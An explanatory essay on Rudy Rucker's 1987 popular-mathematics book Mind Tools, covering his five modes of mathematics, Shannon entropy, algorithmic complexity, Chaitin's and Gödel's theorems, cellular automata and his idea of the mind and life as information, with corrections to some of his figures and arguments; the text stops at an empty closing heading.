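# Rudy Rucker's Mind Tools (1987): information, logic and the mind as computation

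## The book and its five ways of seeing a pattern

Rudy Rucker's *Mind Tools: The Five Levels of Mathematical Reality* (1987) is a book of popular mathematics. Rucker sorts mathematics into number, space, logic, infinity and information, and uses information to connect the other four. He also asks how far a person is a pattern of information.

Rucker is an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. He earned his doctorate in mathematics from Rutgers University in 1973, taught for ten years, and left in 1982 to write full time. That year he published *Infinity and the Mind*, a popular account of set theory, and *Software*, a novel about artificial intelligence. He was writing *Mind Tools* in January 1986, the date given in one of its passages. Later in 1986 he became a professor of computer science at San José State University, where he stayed until 2004.

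The book has an introduction and four long chapters, on number, space, logic and infinity. Information comes up in all of them and is the main subject of the later part of the infinity chapter. Rucker starts by claiming that mathematics is the study of pure pattern and that everything in the cosmos is a pattern. If so, a mathematician should be able to look at any ordinary object in terms of number, space, logic, infinity and information, and Rucker tries this with the reader's right hand.

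As number, the hand is a five and a long list of measurements: hairs, wrinkles, the length of each finger in millimetres, temperature, the rate of blood flow. As space, it is a solid without holes, joined to the rest of the body, with branching blood vessels and fingers shaped roughly like cones with the tips cut off. As logic, it is a machine with rules, such as that pulling a particular tendon moves a particular bone and that the hand jerks back when it touches fire. As infinity, it takes up infinitely many points of mathematical space, and its skin shows finer detail the more closely one looks. Mathematicians call such endlessly detailed shapes fractals.

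Rucker offers several ways to measure the information in a hand. One is the length of the DNA instructions for building it. Another is the number of questions someone would have to ask to build a replica, including its scars and freckles. A third is the length of the shortest computer program that could answer any question about the hand. These measures can disagree. Identical twins start from the same DNA, so the DNA measure gives their hands the same score, but someone building replicas would need a new set of answers for each twin's scars. The example also shows that information, the fifth mode, is the odd one out, because it measures how long a description of the hand has to be, while the other four modes describe the hand itself.

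### Two kinds of quantity and two bridges

The scheme starts from the distinction between discrete and continuous quantities. Discrete quantities, such as sheep in a flock, come in separate units, so we ask how many there are. Continuous quantities, such as distance and weight, vary smoothly, so we ask how much there is. Counting leads to number, and measuring leads to space. Some things can be treated either way. A triangle, for example, can be seen as three dots or as three joined lines.

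Rucker refuses to say which of the two comes first. Smooth-looking matter consists of atoms, but a physicist can also think of atoms as bumps in smooth space. He borrows the word "complementarity" from the physicist Niels Bohr, who held that an electron is in some respects a particle and in others a wave, and that nobody should expect to reduce either description to the other.

Rucker then treats logic and infinity as two ways of crossing between number and space. Logic lets a short row of symbols describe a smooth shape. For example, the equation y = x² fixes every one of a parabola's infinitely many points. Similarly, Euclid's five axioms capture a great deal about all the points and lines of a plane. Later in the book, Rucker makes this idea exact. He requires a formal theory to have a finite description, which means that someone could program a computer to list every theorem that follows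 from its axioms and rules.

Infinity connects number and space by dividing space into ever smaller parts. An endless decimal such as 1.5463… picks out one point on a line, and each further digit narrows the interval in which the point lies. Calculus treats a smooth curve as a staircase with infinitely many tiny steps. Rucker thinks number, space, logic and infinity are basic because they match features of the world: things come in lumps, things shade into one another, different things resemble each other, and the world has no obvious edge. He also points out that most high schools already teach all four as arithmetic, geometry, algebra and calculus.

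The bit upsets the even balance between discrete and continuous. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as the setting of an on-off switch. In the chapter on space, Rucker asks how much information it takes to say where a pencil mark lies on a line ten centimetres long. An exact answer would have endless digits, but he cannot tell apart marks much closer than a millimetre, so the line has about 100 distinguishable places. Six yes-or-no choices can separate 64 places and seven can separate 128, so giving the position takes six or seven bits. Measuring a continuous quantity therefore turns it into a short run of discrete choices.

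He concludes from examples like this that digital (discrete) and analog (smoothly varying) processes differ only in degree, and that a complicated enough digital computation can model any physical process as precisely as anyone likes. The pencil mark shows only that a finite number of bits can record a measurement. Predicting what a physical system will do next is a different task, and here Rucker stresses his claim more than he argues for it. The claim is important because it would cover brains, which are physical processes. He does draw on Bohr to qualify his view, writing that treating communication as an exchange of bits need not mean that bits are all there is.

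### Information as the fifth mode

Rucker introduces information through a playful geometric analogy. Three points at equal distances from each other make a triangle, and four make a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. A fifth point equally far from the other four needs a fourth dimension, but the figure can still be represented on paper, so he looks for a fifth concept to put at the empty corner.

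A better reason why information connects the other four is that they all supply material for the same activity. Working a mathematical problem means turning a question into an answer: a shape into an area, an equation into its solution, axioms into a theorem. Each technique is an algorithm, a recipe for changing one piece of information into another, and computers run algorithms. This also makes information a description of mathematical work in general rather than a fifth subject next to geometry. The word "Levels" in the subtitle is unhelpful here because it suggests a ranking, whereas the text speaks of complementary modes of thought.

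The fifth mode is urgent because of computers, especially universal computers, which can imitate any other digital computer given the right program and enough time and memory. A universal computer can be very simple, because the program contains the complexity of whatever is being imitated. Rucker reports that, with suitable coding, a design with ten or fewer internal states is enough. Any home computer is universal as long as its owner keeps adding memory.

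What, then, is information? Rucker separates three senses of the word:

- **Message length.** A fat book has more information than a thin one.
- **Complexity.** A weedy lawn has more information than a golf green, because it takes longer to describe.
- **Understanding.** A person gains information by looking, asking, reading, and arguing with an author in the margins.

A message can contain a lot of information in one sense and little in another. Five minutes of silence on the telephone last longer than thirty seconds of lively talk, but the listener learns much less from the silence. A page of random letters is about as complex as a page can be, but nobody learns anything from reading it. So the claim that a brain or a machine "contains a lot of information" is unclear until we know which sense the speaker has in mind.

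Rucker concedes that information has "no universally applicable definition". He compares the concept with energy in the seventeenth century, when scientists knew they had found something important but could not yet say exactly what it was. Part of the difficulty is that information depends on the receiver. In the game of Twenty Questions, twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one famous person from about a million, but they are no use to a recluse who has never heard of any of them. The introduction gives no way to measure understanding, but in later chapters Rucker measures two narrower quantities: the uncertainty that a message removes, following the engineer Claude Shannon, and the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern.

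### Jung, history and the two halves of the brain

Rucker extends the five modes beyond mathematics. He pairs four of them with the mental functions described by the psychologist Carl Jung (sensation, feeling, thinking and intuition). For the fifth, he adds communication, in which he includes memory as communication across time. He also matches each mode to its own period of Western history.

| Mode | Mental activity | Why they match, for Rucker | Period | What marks the period |
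|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Sensation | Both depend on telling things apart | Middle Ages | Scholars label and list |
| Space | Feeling | Both involve merging and connection | Renaissance | Painters adopt perspective |
| Logic | Thinking | Both look for underlying structure | Industrial Revolution | Machines run by predictable cause and effect |
| Infinity | Intuition | Both reach for reality as a whole | Modern times | Certainty gives way in physics and society |
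| Information | Communication | Both concern patterns that travel | Computer age | People see themselves as finite information processors |

Rucker knows that his scheme may look forced. He retells the Greek story of Procrustes, the outlaw who stretched his guests or cut parts off them to fit the bed, and after matching the modes to Jung's categories he asks, "Just how long was Procrustes's bed, anyway?" The fit is loose. The introduction pairs sensation with number because he considers sensations granular, but in the chapter on space he remarks that heat and loudness seem to increase smoothly, which would pair them with space instead.

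The history also doesn't fit the table neatly. Isaac Newton's *Principia* of 1687 appears under the Industrial Revolution, while Alessandro Volta's work on electricity and frogs' muscles, from the 1790s, appears under the Renaissance, so the later discovery illustrates the earlier age. The table can help a reader remember the five modes, but it gives no independent evidence that there are five.

The last row matters most for the rest of the book. Rucker writes that computers have spread a new world view in which "everything is information", and that people now find it reasonable to say that the world is made of information at the deepest level. Here he reports this change of outlook without arguing that it is correct. Someone could agree that a long enough string of bits would describe any object and still deny that the object consists of bits.

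Laboratory evidence can directly test only one part of the scheme, its pairing with the brain. In the introduction, Rucker cites studies of brain injury from the 1960s and later scans of brain metabolism, and says that the left half of the brain thinks in terms of number and the right half in terms of space. Neuroscientists do find some specialisation. In most people the left hemisphere does more to produce speech, and damage to the right more often disrupts attention to space. But comparing quantities engages areas in both hemispheres, and large imaging studies have not found that some people rely more on the left hemisphere overall and others on the right.

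So the division is not anatomically accurate. Rucker partly withdraws it in the chapter on space, where he calls it fine "as metaphor" and notes that both halves of the brain consist of the same kinds of components. This does little to weaken his argument, because he never derived the split between number and space from the brain. He thought it more likely that the split is a feature of the world and that brains evolved to cope with it.

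The scheme is more useful in the chapter on logic than in the table of ages. Rucker explains Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal theories five times there, once in each mode, and each mode gives the reader a new way to understand a hard proof.

### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers noticed the same unevenness. *Just a Couple of Guys Sitting Around Crunching Numbers*, the Los Angeles Times review (May 1987), praised the book's originality but complained that the level changed abruptly, with clear and opaque passages side by side. The reviewer found the account of one theorem about the limits of proof quite good, but was "befuddled" by the closely related problem of predicting whether a program will work properly. The reviewer also could not see what the chapters on number and space had to do with information, and thought the book got going only in its second half. At the end, Rucker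 declares that reality is a vast computation by a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by one fixed rule. The reviewer concluded that there is "less here than meets the naked eye".

The complaint about number and space is only partly fair. In those chapters Rucker shows how to turn counted and measured things into bits, and his later talk of the world as information depends on that step. But he digresses a good deal, into lucky numbers, bathroom tiles and the names of curves, and a reader could easily miss the point. Publishers Weekly put the plan more plainly than the book often does when it said that Rucker analyses each of the other four building blocks from the standpoint of information. Its notice of *Mind Tools* otherwise describes the contents and offers no real judgement.

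Tom Schulte (2014) reviewed the Dover reprint of *Mind Tools* for the Mathematical Association of America. He found its philosophy idiosyncratic, and less cohesive and far-reaching than the work of writers such as Douglas Hofstadter (*Gödel, Escher, Bach*). A passage in which Rucker likens 0 to an egg and 1 to a sperm made him wonder why Dover had bothered to reprint the book. He thought much better of the mathematics, calling the central chapters readable and entertaining. He recommended the pages on algebraic curves to first-year calculus students and judged the chapter on logic the best at introducing higher concepts to non-mathematicians. The pages on curves are in the chapter on space, whose relevance the newspaper reviewer had not seen. But Schulte was judging the book as an introduction to mathematics, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the five modes form a coherent whole.

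## How the book measures information and complexity

### Counting possible messages

The simplest measure in *Mind Tools* is the uncertainty that a message removes, and it works by counting the messages that might have arrived. If there are M of them, Rucker gives the information in any one of them as

I = log2 M

where log2 M is the power of 2 that equals M. Two possible messages give one bit, four give two and eight give three. Twenty Questions works for a pool of about a million famous people because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Each well-chosen question halves the pool, and twenty halvings leave one name.

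The formula holds only if all M messages are equally likely, which Rucker does not mention when he introduces it. If some are likelier than others, the right measure is an average, which Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), applied to the letters and words of English:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the probability of each message, and Σ means adding up over all messages. A message with probability p carries −log2 p bits, so rare messages carry more than common ones. An example in Goshen College's *Entropy of the English language* has four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The average is 1.75 bits per symbol, compared with 2 if all four were equally likely. A code can achieve this saving by using one binary digit for the most common symbol, two for the next and three for each of the rare ones. The message AAAATTCG then takes 14 digits instead of 16.

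Rucker needs this general formula for one of his examples. He says that a novel by Vladimir Nabokov carries more information than a Gothic romance, because a missing word might take a dozen guesses in Nabokov and only two in the romance. Twelve equally likely candidates for the missing word would mean about 3.6 bits, and two would mean one bit. The comparison works only because some words are much more likely than others in a given place. If every word in the dictionary were equally likely, the two books would carry the same information per word.

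Rucker also reports that Shannon put normal written English at about 9.14 bits per word, but Shannon's paper gives 11.82. Shannon assumed that the nth most common word has a probability of roughly 0.1/n, and he cut the list off at 8,727 words, where he took the probabilities to add up to one. Summing his series to that point gives 9.14 bits, so the printed figure looks like an arithmetic error, which Rucker seems to have corrected without saying so. The cut-off was also wrong. Yavuz (1974), in *Zipf's law and entropy*, moved it to 12,366 words and gave 9.27 bits. Summing to that point actually gives 9.72, so two digits may have been transposed in print. With the arithmetic corrected, both cut-offs give between nine and ten bits per word.

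A more serious problem is that this method treats each word as if it came on its own. In another part of the paper, Shannon had someone guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and told them the right letter after each miss. They got 89 of 129 letters right, and most of the misses came at the start of words and syllables. From tests like this, with up to 100 letters of context, he estimated that English carries about one bit per letter. The figure would be 4.70 if all 26 letters were equally likely, and 4.14 if one allowed only for how common each letter is. The estimate is rough. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Shannon's limits as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At his average of 4.5 letters per word, one bit per letter is less than five bits per word, about half of Rucker's figure. A guessing test could also distinguish Nabokov from a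 Gothic romance, which the 9.14 can't do because it comes from one frequency table for the whole language.

### Turning text and drawings into bits

Rucker turns text into numbers by treating the blank and the 26 letters as digits in base 27. The blank is 0, a is 1 and z is 26. Just as 42 means 4 × 10 + 2, "hi" means 8 × 27 + 9, or 225. If punctuation marks become blanks, any book is a single large number. A paperback of 700,000 symbols is one of about 27^700,000 possible strings of that length, a number with roughly a million digits. Each symbol carries log2 27, or 4.75 bits, so the book has 3.3 million bits. But nearly all those strings are gibberish that a reader of English would never consider. At one bit per letter, a readable book of the same length would have only about 700,000 bits.

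The effect of the method of description is even clearer with drawings. Rucker lays a grid of 128 by 128 cells over a quick scrawl. Naming a cell takes 14 bits, seven for the row and seven for the column, so if the scrawl passes through 500 cells, listing them all takes 7,000 bits. Because a pen line moves only between neighbouring cells, it is enough to name the first cell and then give 499 steps (right, left, up or down) at two bits each, which takes 1,012 bits. Rucker's most compact method is to pick 50 points on the scrawl and have a standard procedure fit a smooth algebraic curve through them (one whose equation uses whole-number powers of x and y). The 50 points have 100 coordinates, which need 700 bits at seven bits each.

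These figures are not strictly comparable. The list and the chain of steps reproduce every cell, while the curve only approximates them, and Rucker admits that the curve might do badly on a spiky scrawl. None of the totals includes the bits needed for the instructions, and the 700 bits are useless to a receiver who does not know how to fit curves.

Rucker makes the same point with the song "Happy Birthday". In a code with five binary digits per letter, the full text takes 505 bits. A receiver who understands the word "chorus" needs only 345. Someone who knows the song needs only the title and the person's name, which take 160 bits. If the song has just come up, the words "the song" are enough and take 40 bits, and a receiver who expects nothing else needs a single bit.

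### The shortest program

Rucker chooses one universal computer, U, as the receiver so that his measure doesn't depend on who is listening. He defines the algorithmic complexity of a pattern as the length of the shortest program that makes U print the pattern and stop. Gregory Chaitin of IBM, the Soviet mathematician A. N. Kolmogorov and R. J. Solomonoff developed this approach in the 1960s.

A pattern's complexity can be far smaller than its size. For example, "thirteen to the thousandth power" is a short name for a number with 1,114 decimal digits, or 3,701 binary digits (the book gives 3,654 because of rounding). A pattern's complexity can never be much larger than its size, because a program can always consist of the instruction "print the following" and the pattern itself.

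Most patterns have no short name, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten digits shorter. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself.

The choice of U still affects a pattern's complexity, but only up to a constant. Any universal computer can imitate any other by first loading a fixed imitation program, so changing machines can raise the complexity by no more than that program's length. A difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a pattern of billions of bits, but it can matter more than anything else for something as short as a song, since an engineer could build a machine with "Happy Birthday" as a one-digit command.

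There is also no general way to compute complexity. Trying all programs in order of length until one prints the pattern doesn't always work, because some programs run forever and, by Turing's theorem, no general method can identify all of them. If a 500-bit program prints a pattern, the pattern's complexity is at most 500 bits. It may be lower, because a 300-bit program that is still running might eventually print the same pattern.

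### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin used this difficulty to prove a limit on proof, in a theorem that Rucker dates to 1965. If a formal theory T can handle ordinary arithmetic and is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), then there is a number t such that T cannot prove, of any particular string, that its complexity is greater than t.

Rucker traces the idea to a puzzle about "The first number that I can't name in ten words". The phrase has ten words and seems to name the number. The proof uses printing instead of naming:

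1. Since T has a finite description, a computer can list its theorems one after another.
2. Choose a large number L. Write a program that goes through the list until it reaches a theorem of the form "string M has complexity greater than L", then prints M and stops.
3. The program consists of the description of T, some fixed instructions for searching, and L itself. Writing L takes only about log2 L bits, so if L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits. For example, if the description and the instructions take a million bits, L can be 1,000,100, which adds just 20.
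4. Suppose T does prove a theorem of this form. The program will find it and print M. But then a program of fewer than L bits prints M, so M's complexity is less than L and the theorem is false.
5. T can follow the program's run step by step, so it can also prove that M's complexity is less than L. T then contradicts itself. A consistent T therefore proves no such theorem, and L is the limit t.

Strings above the limit exist, because there are only finitely many programs of t bits or fewer. For each such string, the statement that its complexity exceeds t is true but T cannot prove it, which is Gödel's theorem. T can prove that such strings exist, by the same count of programs, but it cannot prove that any particular string is one of them. Rucker mistakenly says that T cannot prove they exist.

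Rucker puts the limit for present-day science at under three billion bits. He guesses that a thousand volumes of a million bits each could set out all of modern mathematics and science, and he allows another billion bits for a computer about as clever as a person. A volume of 200,000 words would take about five million bits in his five-digit letter code, but at Shannon's one bit per letter the total is again about a million.

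The result disappointed Rucker, who had taken up information theory hoping to prove that the world is endlessly complex. He now could not prove that its complexity was greater than three billion bits. But people can have excellent evidence for things they cannot prove. If someone tosses a coin ten billion times, the chance that a program of three billion bits or fewer could print the results is less than one in 2^6,999,999,999. Nobody should doubt that those particular results need a longer program, even though nobody could prove it.

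Rucker goes too far when he also concludes that logic can prove nothing significant about objects much more complex than its axioms. Chaitin's theorem rules out only proofs that a string's complexity is above the limit. Elementary arithmetic is a simple theory, but it can prove how many ones any given string contains, or whether the string names an even number, however complex the string is.

The logician Torkel Franzén and the philosopher Panu Raatikainen objected to the related idea that more complex theories can prove more. For example, one could add to arithmetic a new word, "red", and a billion axioms that settle by coin toss which of the first billion numbers are red. This would raise the theory's complexity by about a billion bits. But "red" has nothing to do with sums or primes, so the new theory would prove nothing new about them or about the complexity of strings. Standard set theory,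 by contrast, proves far more than elementary arithmetic from axioms that fit on a page. The limit t also changes with the choice of universal computer, which has nothing to do with how strong the theory is.

Rucker could drop the talk of weight and keep the theorem. A theory's complexity plus a constant is still an upper bound on t, even if the true limit is much lower, and his argument about three billion bits requires only an upper bound.

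### Simple rules and long computations

If the world might have a short explanation, it is natural to ask where all its detail comes from. Rucker looks for an answer in cellular automata. The best known is Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. Each cell of a square grid is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. At every tick of the clock, all the cells follow one rule:

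- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next tick.

A row of three live cells turns into a column at the next tick, then back into a row at the one after. The two end cells die because they have only one live neighbour each, while the middle cell has two and survives. The cells just above and below the middle touch all three live cells, so they come alive. Other patterns include "gliders", which travel across the grid, "glider guns", which send out endless streams of gliders, and one very large pattern that builds copies of itself. Conway also helped to prove that Life is a universal computer.

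Such patterns can look messy and still have very low complexity, because the rule, the starting pattern and the number of ticks are enough to reproduce them. At MIT, Rucker visited Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, who ran automata on a screen of 65,536 cells with four colours. Listing the colour of every cell takes 131,072 bits. A typical rule took 32 bits, a starting block of nine coloured cells takes 18, and a tick count of one million takes 20. So about 70 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the set-up, can replace the full list.

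The 70 bits do not include the computational work, which in this case is some 65 billion updates of single cells. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Chaitin's, proposed measuring this work by "logical depth", which Rucker defines as the number of steps U needs to produce a pattern from its shortest program.

A string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and its depth is the number of steps that program takes. A string of K ones, which Rucker compares to a crystal, has a very short program ("print K ones") that runs for about K steps. A random string of K digits is more like a gas. Its shortest program is essentially "print the following" with the whole string attached, which also takes about K steps. The random string is about as complex as a string of its length can be, but it is shallow because the program only has to copy it. As an example of a deep string,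 Rucker suggests computing pi to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) binary places and keeping only the last billion digits. The program is tiny, and he thinks there is probably no shorter one, but it needs more than a googol steps.

Bennett also argued that extremely deep strings must exist. His argument uses a program that runs every program shorter than K bits for an enormous number of steps, N, and then prints the first K-bit string that none of them has printed. Such a string exists because there are 2^K strings of that length and only 2^K − 1 shorter programs. If K is large and N has a short name, this program can be much shorter than K bits, so the string has low complexity. But no program shorter than K bits can print it within N steps, so its shortest program must take more than N steps. Rucker sets N at 10^(10^K), but any number with a short enough name would do.

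Bennett suggested that depth might be what distinguishes living things, since a fertilised egg's DNA is something like a short program that takes a very long time to run. The scars and freckles that a body picks up by chance would then count towards its complexity rather than its depth. Rucker applies both Chaitin's theorem and Bennett's argument to the world as a whole. The theorem implies that nobody can prove the world has no simple explanation, and Bennett's argument implies that a simple explanation could take impossibly long to turn into predictions.

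In the 1960s, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin proposed that the entire physical world is a three-dimensional cellular automaton, with tiny cells that update about 10^33 times a second. Rucker raises the objection that heat, loudness and distance seem to vary smoothly, and replies that the cells may be too small for anyone to notice. His reply makes the proposal compatible with everyday experience but gives no evidence for it. A cubic grid would also have special directions, along its rows and columns, and physicists have found no such directions in empty space.

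In arguing for this picture, Rucker treats the world's great depth as a fact but its simple origin only as a possibility. In the list of "debatable" conclusions at the end of the book, he states outright that the world started very simply and behaves like a cellular automaton. Chaitin's theorem doesn't support this stronger claim, because we can be unable to rule out a short program without having found one. The claim also depends on physics. If the world is a deterministic automaton with a fixed rule, its complexity can grow only by the few bits needed to count the time steps. If quantum events are truly random, as quantum theory is usually interpreted, they keep adding bits that no earlier state contained, and the world's complexity keeps rising.

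## Whether a mind is a system that processes information

Rucker's case that minds process information starts from his claim that digital computation can model any physical process as precisely as anyone likes. The case doesn't depend on his picture of the universe as a cellular automaton. One of his examples is tone of voice, which seems to vary smoothly. He supposes there are about a million distinguishable ways to say a word, so twenty extra bits per word would record the tone. If brains are physical, digital computation should be able to model them too, and it makes sense to ask how many bits a state of mind takes.

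### Counting thoughts and lives

Rucker takes the brain to have three billion synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another, and treats each as a switch that is on or off. He supposes that a list of which synapses are firing is enough to specify a thought, so there would be 2^(3×10^9) possible states of mind. He rounds this to 10^(10^9), a one followed by a billion zeros.

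To count possible lives rather than thoughts, Rucker borrows the machine in the film *Brainstorm*, which records one person's brain activity and plays it back to someone else as experience. He guesses that 500 samples a second would be enough, so a trillion samples would cover about 63 years. If each sample could be any of 10^(10^9) possible states, the number of possible lives is 10^(10^9) raised to the trillionth power, or 10^(10^21).

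Three billion is far too low. The brain has some 86 billion nerve cells, many of them with thousands of synapses, and a common rough estimate of the total is now 100 trillion. The same sums then come out as follows:

| | Rucker's count | With 100 trillion synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states of mind | 10^(10^9) | 10^(3×10^13) |
| Possible lives | 10^(10^21) | 10^(3×10^25) |
| Paperbacks needed to record one state | About 1,000 | About 30 million |

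Real synapses also vary in strength. Allowing each one sixteen settings instead of two would multiply the exponents by four. None of this affects the argument, which needs only a finite number. The count of lives is also too high because it lets any state follow any other. Rucker says brain states don't change very quickly or unpredictably. He uses this to justify taking only 500 samples a second, but it also means nobody could live through most of the sequences he counts.

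The assumption that a thought is a pattern of firing matters much more, because it turns a count of brain states into a count of thoughts. Rucker calls his approach crude and doesn't defend the assumption. Even someone who thinks the brain produces all thought could object that a snapshot of firing leaves out the connections that store memories. Two brains with the same synapses firing but different connections would go on to do different things, and it isn't obvious that they were having the same thought. Adding a list of connections to the description would answer this objection, and the description would still be finite. But someone who thinks experience is more than brain activity can accept the arithmetic and deny that it counts thoughts.

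Near the end of the book, Rucker argues that the finite number of brain states limits what a person can produce. He imagines starting in some brain state, with endless paper but no further input, and writing until he has finished. Each starting state leads to one pattern, so he can produce no more patterns than he has states. He calls a pattern "inconceivable" if producing it takes a program too long for the brain's three billion switches. For example, someone might learn the position of every blade of grass on a putting green, but not of every blade in Nebraska.

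The limit applies to complexity, not size, so 10^(10^9) is conceivable while some smaller numbers are not. This seems paradoxical, because if W is the first inconceivable number, a person should be able to think of W − 1 and add one. Rucker answers that the program for W − 1 already fills the available memory, so there is no room for the instruction to add one.

### The life fractal and the life box

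Rucker also describes a person by what they could tell someone, because a list of firing synapses would mean nothing to a friend or a grandchild. He calls this description a life fractal.

Rucker imagines it as a text on a computer. The first screen describes half a minute of his own life. At 4:08 on a Tuesday in July, he is writing about fractals and takes a puff of a cigarette. The reader can continue the story on the next screen, or pick a word and open a menu. The menu for "cigarette" offers his brand, his first experiences of smoking, facts about tobacco, his feelings about cancer, and other smokers he knows. Choosing the first experiences brings up a baseball game in Louisville when he was about fourteen. Every important word on that screen has its own menu, so the reader could go on to baseball or to the friend who was with him. An "undo" key leads back to earlier branching points.

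Readers today will recognise this as hypertext. Rucker calls it a fractal because a closer look at any item reveals more detail, and because no word is more central than the others. He also treats each line of questioning as a separate dimension. The possible questions seem endless, so he places the life fractal in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Different people's fractals meet at shared events or beliefs and together form one enormous fractal.

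The endless branching is hard to reconcile with a finite brain, because a person with finitely many states and a finite life can give only finitely many answers. Rucker says only that the branching would "ideally" go on forever, so the infinite version is best read as an idealisation, like his treatment of coastlines as fractals.

Few people would type all this in, so he proposes a small computer called a life box. Its owner, probably retired, would tell it reminiscences in any order. It would store and cross-reference them, and occasionally ask a question to clear up a confusing link. After a few months the owner could pass it on, so that grandchildren could find out what their grandfather was like. Rucker sees copying his own life fractal as a step towards "software immortality", and he predicts that the first person to design a good life box will become a millionaire. He has since dated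 his first account of the idea to three or four years after his novel *Software*. In *Rudy Predicted Software Immortality* (2024), he writes that large language models have brought it at least a step closer.

Rucker says that, seen from the outside, he is the same thing as his complete life fractal. But he adds that on the inside he has feelings of time passing, of being alive and of having free will, and that the identity holds only "in terms of what I can actually tell about my life". This makes the claim close to true by definition, because the life fractal is everything a person could tell. The life fractal also omits some things an outsider can observe, such as how someone walks or plays the piano. Rucker compares using it to talking with him over a teletype line, which wouldn't convey these things either.

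The limit also weakens the promise of immortality. A perfect life box would save what other people could learn by asking. The owner's survival, in any sense the owner would care about, depends on the inside view, which the identity leaves out. Rucker still calls the hardware "almost incidental" and says the pattern is what counts. His argument supports this for someone who wants to know about his life, but he gives no reason to think the feelings would continue on different hardware.

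### If people were only information

Earlier in the same chapter, Rucker comes to a case that shows what can go wrong when only information counts. While explaining exponential growth, he turns to overpopulation. Bacteria in a dish die off in patches, and the survivors soon fill the gaps. People eat a tenth of the crabs in Chesapeake Bay every year, and nobody mourns them. He asks why a famine or an earthquake should be different. By this reasoning, most people are much alike, and if a few million died, the world would lose little information, because their relatives would still carry their genes and other people would share their skills and knowledge.

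Rucker finds the argument logical but refuses to accept it, because it implies that nothing would really matter about all his friends and relatives dying tomorrow. He says that, as a person, he cares about people as individuals, and that a crab might see things differently.

Rucker doesn't say which premise is false. He could have denied that people are nearly interchangeable, since every life fractal has many details that no one else's has. But he would still have been measuring the loss in bits, and a set of good life boxes would then make the deaths almost harmless. Measuring in bits also gives absurd rankings, because a long string of coin tosses can have higher complexity than anything a person ever said. His own reply works better because he rejects this measure. On his view, the deaths matter because of who dies, however much information survives. It follows that a full description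 of people as information would leave out why they matter to one another.

### Gödel's sentence and Turing's program

In the chapter on logic, Rucker asks what a finite system of rules can do, and so what a mind could do if it were such a system. The first limit is Gödel's theorem, which follows from Chaitin's, as shown in the previous section. In his own proof of 1930, Gödel constructed a specific sentence that a theory cannot prove.

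Let M be a formal theory of arithmetic that proves only true statements. Every formula can be given a code number, just as the letters of a text can be read as the digits of a number in base 27. Because M has a finite description, the property "x is the number of a sentence that M can prove" can itself be written as a statement about whole numbers. Let Sub(k) be the number of the sentence we get by replacing the variable in formula number k with k. Let E(x) be the formula "M cannot prove the sentence whose number is Sub(x)", and let e be the number of this formula. Replacing x with e gives the sentence E(e), whose number is Sub(e), so E(e) means that M cannot prove E(e).

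So E(e) amounts to "M cannot prove this sentence". If M proved E(e), then E(e) would be false, but M proves nothing false. M therefore cannot prove E(e), which makes E(e) true. Adding E(e) to M as a new axiom doesn't make the theory complete, because the enlarged theory has a new sentence of the same kind.

Turing's theorem of 1936 concerns programs. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Turing showed that no single program can do this in every case:

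1. Suppose there were a checker C. Given a program P and data D, it outputs 1 if P eventually stops when run on D, and 0 if P runs forever.
2. Use C to build another program, C#. It takes any program P, makes a second copy to serve as data, and has C check what P does when run on its own code. If C outputs 1, C# goes into an endless loop. If C outputs 0, C# stops.
3. Now run C# on its own code.
4. If C outputs 1 for this run, meaning that it will stop, it loops forever. If C outputs 0, it stops. C is wrong either way, so no such checker exists.

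It follows that no program can work out, for every other program, a limit on how long it will run if it stops. If one could, a checker could tell whether any program stops by running it up to its limit. Rucker uses this to explain why the hourglass on an Apple computer's screen was a still picture. His explanation goes too far, because a computer can often estimate how long a particular job will take, such as copying a file.

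Some famous questions in mathematics are also cases of the halting problem. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A short program can test the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception, so anyone who knew whether it stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

Alonzo Church proved a closely related theorem, also in 1936. A computer can list everything that follows from a theory's axioms, but no program can decide, for every sentence, whether it will ever appear on the list. If a sentence has no proof, someone watching the list for it could wait forever.

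### Myhill's three classes

In a 1952 paper, the logician John Myhill used these results to sort properties into three classes. A property is computable if a program can always tell whether something has it, as with being a prime number. It is listable if a program can list everything that has it, even if no program can always recognise what lacks it. For programs, eventually stopping is a listable property, because a computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer and list each one when it stops. Myhill called properties that are neither computable nor listable "prospective". By Gödel's theorem, truth in arithmetic is prospective.

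Rucker explains the middle class with a scene at the gates of heaven. St Peter reads out an endless list of qualifications, such as saving a life, giving ten dollars to someone on the street, or being born in 1946. Each of the saved eventually hears one that applies to them, but the damned never learn that they are damned, because the next one might always apply to them.

Following Myhill, Rucker extends the classes to human life. He says it is computable whether a page is grammatical English, because one can check the words and sentence forms. It is only listable whether the page will ever mean something to a given reader, or whether an author will ever want to write it. Truth, beauty and virtue are prospective, because no procedure can recognise or produce every instance of them.

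He presents this as a metaphor, and it cannot be more than that. There are only finitely many pages of a given length, and any property of finitely many things is computable in the technical sense, because a program can contain a table of the right answers. Nobody knows how to fill in the table for beauty, but the theorems of Church and Gödel are not about that kind of ignorance. The metaphor does make a sensible point about art. If artistic merit were computable, an academy could test for it, and the pictures it rejected would all be bad. Rucker's example is the Salon des Refusés, the Paris exhibition of paintings that the official jury had rejected.

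### Is thought mechanical?

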